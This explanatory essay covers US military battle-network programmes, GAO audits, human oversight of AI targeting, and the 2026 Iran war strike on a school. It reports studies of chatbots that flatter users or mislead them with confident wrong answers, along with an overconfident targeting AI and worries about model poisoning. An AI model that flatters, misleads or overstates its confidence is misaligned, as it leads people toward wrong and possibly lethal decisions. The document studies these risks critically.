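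The argument was also about money. Tucker pointed out in Defense One's *Project Overmatch + Project Convergence, updated* (2021) that a common standard raises the question of who has to reformat or recode their systems. The service whose format is adopted has less to change. Even small differences could cause trouble. At Yuma in 2021, a team from the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, found that the Army, Navy and Marines used the same series of messages in different ways, Defense One reported. The team proposed adding a few fields that everyone would use in the same way.

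By March 2021 Tucker thought the Army and Navy were "beginning to win". He was right that the Air Force was losing its lead, but money had at least as much to do with it as data standards. No one else's standard clearly prevailed either. In 2025 GAO still found data connections that were incompatible across the Defense Department, and officials told its auditors there would be no single data repository or integration layer.

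### Were the on-ramps defunded?

In November 2021 Tucker wrote that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had "essentially defunded" the on-ramp demonstrations that year, partly because the services' systems were difficult to integrate. That is roughly right about the demonstrations, but it overstates Kendall's role.

Congress made the first cut to ABMS, before Kendall took office at the end of July 2021. It gave the programme $159 million for fiscal 2021 instead of the $302 million the Air Force had requested, according to Defense News' *Air Force curtails ABMS demos after budget slashed by Congress* (2021). The Air Force cancelled its sixth on-ramp, which it had planned to hold with Australia. In Air Force Times' *The Air Force’s new ABMS strategy*, General Dave Allvin, the service's vice chief of staff, called the cut a wake-up call that the programme had become too nebulous and too focused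 on demonstrations. By June the Air Force had stopped using the name "on-ramp" and was asking for $204 million for 2022, according to a news summary from George Washington University, but it still planned to continue the experiments.

He then changed the programme's purpose. In a September speech, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force ABMS Refocus* (2021), he said ABMS had not focused enough on "specific, measurable improvements". He objected to any demonstration that the Air Force could not link to a real operational gain. The measures he had in mind included the ratio of enemy to American losses and the number of targets the Air Force could attack in a given time, according to C4ISRNET's *New US Air Force secretary to shake up Advanced Battle Management Program*. He ordered the programme to work out what information it would send and why, neither of which was clear from Roper's "seconds".

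Tucker explained the decision differently in his podcasts. He paraphrased Kendall as saying that ABMS cost too much and that the Air Force should "let the Army take the lead", but Kendall's published reasons do not include handing the lead to the Army. Tucker also said that Congress's unhappiness was a big part of why Kendall cut the programme, which fits the budget record better than the explanation in his article.

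ABMS survived and grew. The Air Force requested more than $1 billion for it for fiscal 2026, about five times the 2022 request, so "defunded" is accurate only for the frequent public demonstrations. When those ended, outsiders lost some of their few chances to learn what had failed.

### A war game without a network

In October 2020, a month after the cruise missile test, the US military lost a classified war game that included a battle over Taiwan. Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021) reported the loss the following July. Tara Copp, not Tucker, wrote the story, according to the publication's newsletter (Defense One (2021)).

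Her source, General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an opposing team that had studied American methods for 20 years "just ran rings around us". The American side had gathered its ships and aircraft so they could support each other, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. It had also planned on having information everywhere, as American forces had since the first Gulf War, but it lost its networks almost immediately.

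Hyten responded with four directives to the services, one of them for JADC2. He wanted forces to spread out to survive but still strike together, which requires more communication. He said the goal was to be "fully connected to a combat cloud" at any time and place. The war game therefore supported the case for JADC2 but also showed how it could fail. If an enemy can cut the network at the start, a plan that depends on a better network also needs a way to fight without one.

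Tucker knew about this problem. In November 2021 he said that simulations in 2017 had convinced the Joint Chiefs that they would lose to China without highly networked warfare, and that China would begin by attacking the network. The March podcast had also included a warning from William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. He said that the air operations centre in Qatar had brought together data from the whole Middle East, and that this strength became "a tremendous vulnerability" once Iran could threaten the base.

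The Air Force had a partial answer in edgeONE, software that keeps data on the user's device when the link to the cloud fails and updates it when the link returns. A pilot or battery commander would still have the last picture received, but the enemy could move before the link returned. The September test included simulated attacks on satellites, but its planners knew in advance how those attacks would unfold, while the war game had an opponent who was trying to win.

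### Secrecy rules, and GAO's verdict

Like enemy jamming, the Pentagon's own secrecy rules can keep data from moving. A senior defence official told reporters at Yuma in November 2021 that classification would be a major focus in the coming year, because overclassification threatened timely sharing. More than three years later, GAO called overly restrictive classification a significant hindrance, and the officials it interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. Its auditors heard of a database that was critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but was labelled as closed to foreigners.

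Besides Washington's permission, sharing data sometimes requires an agreement between the allies themselves, which better software cannot replace. If Australia and Japan each have an agreement to share data with the United States but none with each other, officials told GAO, the Pentagon cannot put both into the same network.

GAO also found that the department had moved away from its original aim. It had promoted JADC2 as linking "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely saw this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The team coordinating the effort wrote in briefing papers that JADC2 was not an acquisition programme, a concept with a single end state, or "primarily sensor-to-shooter". That makes it hard to tell how close the effort is to success. Staff at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed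 to it.

The audit did praise the repeated small experiments in GIDE and at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where a targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation. Officers there believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, but they had not shown that it could. The commands did not share their lessons widely, and some officials feared becoming dependent on the single company whose AI software the experiments used. GAO recommended a framework for measuring progress, a way to share lessons and a plan for addressing the obstacles. The department agreed with the last two and partly with the first, saying its existing process for managing investments could measure progress. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

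### Aircraft lost in the Iran war

*As aircraft losses mount, Pentagon wants a software fix* (Washington Technology, April 2026) reported that the American aircraft that had gone down since the start of the war with Iran all lacked a common operating picture. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had requested software that would give crews a moving map with friendly forces, threats and route changes. According to the request, crews of older transport and tanker aircraft still relied heavily on plans made before take-off, voice updates and ageing displays.

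That gap is real, but the article doesn't show that it caused the losses. The article gives a total of seven aircraft but lists eight, and it attributes most of the losses to communication errors and friendly fire, though only four of the eight fit that description.

Kuwaiti forces shot down three F-15E fighters by mistake. Better identification could plausibly have saved them, but the Kuwaitis on the ground needed it most. A new map in an American cockpit would help only if the Kuwaiti air defences also received the aircraft's position in a form they could use and trust. The fourth aircraft, a tanker, was lost after a mid-air accident with another tanker, in part because a transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and position, had failed. Software that combined other sources might have warned the crews if another sensor was tracking the aircraft.

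Iran shot down two more, an F-15E and an A-10 attack aircraft. An up-to-date threat map can help a pilot avoid a known missile battery, but the article contains no evidence that anyone knew where these weapons were and failed to tell the pilots.

American forces themselves destroyed the last two aircraft, MC-130J transports that could not take off from a makeshift runway during the rescue that followed. The article suggests that real-time data on terrain and weather could have solved the problem. It quotes President Trump as saying that the sand was wet, the aircraft were heavy and "we thought there may [be] a problem taking off". If they suspected this before landing, the data would have added little to what they knew.

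## Who decides when targeting runs at machine speed?

In his 2017 Defense One article on the armed nervous system, Tucker compared the plan to network everything with the *Terminator* films, in which a defence contractor persuades the Pentagon to link its weapons to a single artificial intelligence, Skynet, which then goes to war with humanity. He wrote that military leaders hated the comparison. The standard reply was that official policy kept humans overseeing the decision to take a life, or at least able to veto it.

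A human in the loop must approve a strike, so nothing happens while that person hesitates. A human on the loop has only a veto, and the strike goes ahead unless they object in time. The veto therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the system gets faster.

Tucker's 2020 Defense One report from Yuma described FIRESTORM, the Army's weapon-matching software, both as recommending weapons and as issuing orders for mortar fire. It is therefore unclear whether an operator approved the target, approved the use of mortars, or simply relayed the message. In the same report, Lieutenant General Flynn, who wanted programmers near the front, spoke of approval mainly as a delay, saying that soldiers "can't wait three hours" to get a target through "some laborious process".

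General VanHerck gave a firmer assurance in July 2021, after Northern Command's data experiment. He told Tucker and other reporters that Congress and the public needed to understand that "machines aren't making decisions", according to Defense One. He added that commanders were not relying on computers to create options for deterring or defeating an enemy. That second assurance no longer held by 2025, when the Air Force was comparing how quickly software and human staff produced such options.

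### What US policy requires

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) explained that US policy on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy does not require a person to approve every shot, and the phrase does not specify how long the person should have, what they should see, or at which step of the kill chain they should use their judgement. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, put the policy more simply in 2023: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." However, a commander can be responsible for a strike without having looked at the target.

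Close observers describe the policy differently. In their essay for the US Army War College, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras took it to mean a human in the loop for lethal decisions. Tucker called the standard "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter than the official wording.

Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the flexibility is deliberate and sensible. As an example, she says the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably, though the pilots still watch closely and remain responsible. The comparison has limits, because the Navy can test the same launch repeatedly and a pilot knows at once if it has gone wrong, while a targeting officer may never learn who was in a building that was hit.

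The policy became harder to interpret in January 2026, when the Pentagon published a new AI strategy. Tucker reported in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) that the six-page document did not mention the ethical use of AI. One of its seven lead projects was to apply AI agents to everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *Guess who the US military just recruited* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's redefinition of "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws".

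The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Tucker interpreted this to mean that AI would only have to meet the legal standard for force in general. He noted that the strategy did not rescind the older preference for human control, but warned that commanders might each interpret that preference differently or ignore it. His warning is reasonable, but his reading of the clause goes beyond its wording, because limiting what a supplier can forbid does not by itself change the rules a commander has to follow.

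Tucker's headline was also overstated, at least by the Pentagon's account. A month later, he reported in Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026) that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department's AI ethics principles still applied. Michael argued that people in a hierarchy follow directives the secretary has approved, "so that's not an issue", but he named no way of checking that they do.

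Michael wanted the military's safeguards to override those of its suppliers. He described an AI agent that suddenly stops working during an operation because of a restriction its maker built in, and said he could not take that risk. He said Anthropic was the only one of four suppliers holding out. By April, Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google said it still had a red line against autonomous weapons, but Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the company "can't veto usage".

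### Approving, choosing and checking

The phrase "human in the loop" covers different amounts of work. An officer may approve or reject a single strike that the software proposes. Another may choose from a ranked list of weapons or plans, which takes more thought, although the software has already left some options off the list. A third may check the data, such as whether the building on the screen is still a barracks, which may require a new image or a call to another agency. All three tasks end in the same click, so a log of approvals cannot show how much anyone checked.

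When targeting runs at machine speed, a person has time to approve a target but not to assess it. The Air Force hopes AI will let it hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a critical essay in Noema. A single person approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Hill and Gerras quoted a user of Lavender, the AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

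Kahn calls the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that putting a person in front of the machine can therefore create "a false sense of security". Hill and Gerras predicted that overloaded staff would bundle many small decisions into one approval, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reached them. Their prediction is based on psychology rather than measurement, but the Lavender user's account fits it.

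### Confidently wrong

Software usually gives a confidence score with each identification, which should help a hurried officer judge when to look harder. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, describes a test in which the score was misleading. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, said that engineers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its confidence at 90 per cent.

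A commander who receives 100 identifications from such a program and trusts the score will expect ten mistakes and get 75. Striking only above 80 per cent confidence doesn't help, because the program's typical score is higher than that. Asking the same program for a second look doesn't help either. If two looks were independent and each was right 90 per cent of the time, both would be wrong only once in 100 cases. But here the viewing angle causes the error, so a second image from the same angle will probably produce the same error.

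Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. More varied data would help, but according to the article, pictures of Russian and Chinese missiles from many angles are hard to get. This was one test of an experimental program, and Simpson gave no sample size. The result still shows that a commander needs to know how reliable a confidence score is in conditions that differ from the training data.

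### Tucker's case that worse judgement is the greater danger

Tucker made his broadest argument on the subject in March 2026, in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. He wrote that the dispute over autonomous weapons was hiding "a deeper danger" that commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction. He found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users' skills sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

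Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on transformation, told Tucker that people who use AI use their brains differently and must stay able to criticise what it shows them. An unnamed former senior official who had worked on AI in combat settings said safeguards might be missing because of the rush. He said the pressure comes about two weeks into a war, when staff are running through their prepared target list and commanders demand more targets.

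An Anthropic official told Tucker that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military used it. Tucker reported that the company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January raid on Venezuela. The former official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users.

Michael feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model", as Fortune (2026) also reported, and he wanted several suppliers. Tucker presented this worry as a sign that the military partly understood the problem, but it was a different worry. Having several models protects against sabotage of one but does little to help an officer who accepts whatever any of them produces.

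Tucker supported his argument with three academic papers. He described the first as an Air Force Research Laboratory paper in the journal *Cell*. According to Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, it was in fact an opinion paper led by Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California and published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a journal from the same publisher. In the preprint, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) reviewed other people's research and ran no experiments. They argued that language models favour the most probable wording, so writing becomes more uniform and reveals less about its author. The evidence included Reddit posts and college essays. Dehghani told Tucker that the models could also discourage experienced analysts from following a hunch. That is plausible,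 but the review did not test it on analysts.

#### Following a faulty assistant

The second paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), has the strongest evidence. It reports three experiments with 1,372 people at the Wharton School and online. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation in both cases.

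In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it scored 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong advice. They consulted it about half the time, and when its advice was wrong they followed it roughly four times out of five. They were also more confident than the people working alone, by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale.

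The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle, which is closer to the pace of a targeting cell. Without help, they got 32.6 per cent right. Regular users of the chatbot got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others.

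Tucker overstated the result when he wrote that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". The experimenters never told participants that a particular piece of advice was wrong, and those who got feedback saw it only after answering. He also wrote that people spent "less and less time" scrutinising results, but each person took part in a single session, so the experiments could not show a trend.

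The figures also give some support to using an assistant. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet the people who had it averaged about 51 per cent, more than those working alone. If they had followed it just as readily whatever its accuracy, a chatbot that was right about 36 per cent of the time would have made no difference to their score, and one that was right 25 per cent of the time, like Simpson's program, would have lowered it to about 41 per cent. Deciding whether to use such a tool therefore depends on knowing how often it is right in the conditions at hand.

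#### Evidence that only confirms

The third paper dealt with chatbots that agree too readily. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, began with a mathematical argument. A user who has seen data *d*₀ forms a hypothesis *h*\* and asks for another example. A neutral source would draw the example from the real world. A sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples that the user's own hypothesis predicts. If the user takes the new example *d*₁ as independent evidence, then averaged over users

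E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

On average, the group's beliefs have not changed. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit a hypothesis and becomes surer of it, even though it may be wrong.

In an experiment, 557 people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, whereas 2-8-14 would show that the guess is too narrow. Of the people given an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those given random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random numbers.

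The choice of examples mattered more than the chatbots' tone, to which Tucker attributed the effect. A version told to praise people did no worse than the ordinary one. The equivalent in an intelligence cell would be an analyst who suspects that a building is a headquarters and asks the software only for signs that it is. The software finds guards and vehicles, which schools and hospitals can also have, but the analyst has not asked for evidence against the idea.

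### Do the studies apply to targeting staffs?

None of the participants in the experiments was choosing targets. Shaw called them "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map", according to PsyPost. Targeting staffs have training, work in teams and know that a mistake can kill people. Some of their tools, such as image-recognition software, don't converse, so the findings on agreeable chatbots don't apply to those tools.

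Some troops may trust AI too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* recalled a trial in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help. It also quoted Michael as saying that under 2 per cent of the Pentagon's workforce used AI in their jobs. Hegseth has since pushed hard for wider use, telling every member of the department in a December 2025 memo that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day", Fortune (2026) reported.

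In the third Wharton experiment, probably the most useful guide here, paying people and giving them immediate feedback roughly doubled the rate at which they rejected bad advice, but they still accepted most of it. Targeting staff have a stronger motive than 20 cents per answer, but their feedback is usually worse. A damage assessment can confirm that a building was destroyed without revealing that it was the wrong building. Motivation and feedback therefore seem likely to help targeting staff reject bad advice too, but the effect could be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

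In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, who led the Air Force's battle-network programmes, suggested keeping each use of AI narrow so that operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can second-guess it. That works as long as operators still do enough of the job themselves to keep that intuition.

The evidence supports Tucker's view that worse judgement is a real danger, but doesn't show that it is a greater danger than autonomous weapons. The two can also occur together. SecurityWeek reported that Michael wants to give swarms of armed drones more autonomy. The officer who launches a swarm may rely on an AI assessment of what is in the area.

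### The Air Force's tests, and the cost of delay

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of Air Force experiments in 2025. In the second, staff and software had to plan how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. ThreatBeat, a news site summarising a report by Breaking Defense (2025), reported that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds", though not all of the AI's plans would have worked.

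The Air Force reported gains in quality as well as speed from the third experiment. Six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, British and Canadian operators in a simulated battle. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce options, and 48 per cent of those options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tools reached 97 per cent.

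That large difference undermines the assumption that slower human plans are safer. But the Air Force called the results initial and compared the best machines with typical people. It did not explain who judged the plans or how many there were. Organisers added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them.

The Air Force also didn't report how often operators caught a bad plan, which is what matters most for human control. Even at 97 per cent, if errors are independent, about 26 per cent of ten-plan batches will contain at least one bad plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Used as a starting point, the software leaves about 18 minutes for checking and improving the plan. The former official's account of wartime pressure suggests that commanders may want to use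 that time for more targets instead.

A cruise missile can reach its target while officers are still conferring, and soldiers under fire may die waiting for artillery. Hill and Gerras argued that human delay is a risk because each late decision makes the next recommendation more out of date. They concluded that machines able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable. They wrote that such a machine might even choose more compassionately if its designers made it sensitive to human risk. To support this, they cited research in which people saw job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had picked them. This finding is a reason to worry about people who use AI recommendations, but it isn't evidence that a machine alone would be kinder.

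The argument for targeting at machine speed is strongest for missile defence and weakest for strikes on buildings. A headquarters will still be there in an hour, so the commander loses little by having someone check the target again.

### Which commander decides?

JADC2 may also change which human makes the decision. American forces practise mission command, in which a senior officer says what to achieve and leaves subordinates to work out how. One reason is that headquarters used to be too far from the fighting to know enough about it. McGiffin (2024), an Army captain who taught at West Point, argued in *Mission (Command) Complete* that JADC2 removes much of that reason. If a general has near-immediate data and software to analyse it, the layers of command between the general and the fighting become "extraneous and cumbersome".

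McGiffin wanted the military to rethink its doctrine before the technology arrived, and said autonomous weapons might eventually replace some subordinate units. He left it to others to decide where a human must remain in the loop. His proposal would make that harder to decide, because decisions that many junior officers now share would go to fewer people, each with less time and less knowledge of conditions on the ground. Junior officers would also get less practice making decisions on their own, which they would have to do if an enemy cut the network.

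### Maven and the school in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran tested these arguments. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's display for intelligence and targeting, generated coordinates that helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in a ClearanceJobs column. The Wall Street Journal put the total for the first days at over 3,000, according to The Decoder. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* found that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but had not brought strategic success.

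On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school and killed at least 165 children, teachers and parents. US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible. The school stood next to a disused Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A Defense Intelligence Agency database wrongly listed the school as a military facility, the Guardian reported. Nobody had updated the database since at least 2016. CNN reported that Central Command had used outdated information to create the coordinates. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had also missed a note that the building was a school.

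These reports show that the data was bad and the campaign was very fast, but not whether Maven picked the school or whether anyone checked the entry before the strike. Members of Congress asked about Maven's role. An officer who approved the target from its label would have seen a military site, so a human in the loop could easily have let the error through. Someone had to check the data to find the error, and there had been years to do so for a fixed building.

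Software could help with that check by automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times. The review need not be too slow. If each of 1,000 targets took one analyst half an hour, about 63 analysts could review them all in one eight-hour shift. But the Pentagon had been cutting staff who worked on protecting civilians. In February 2026 Hegseth cut the workforce of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times.
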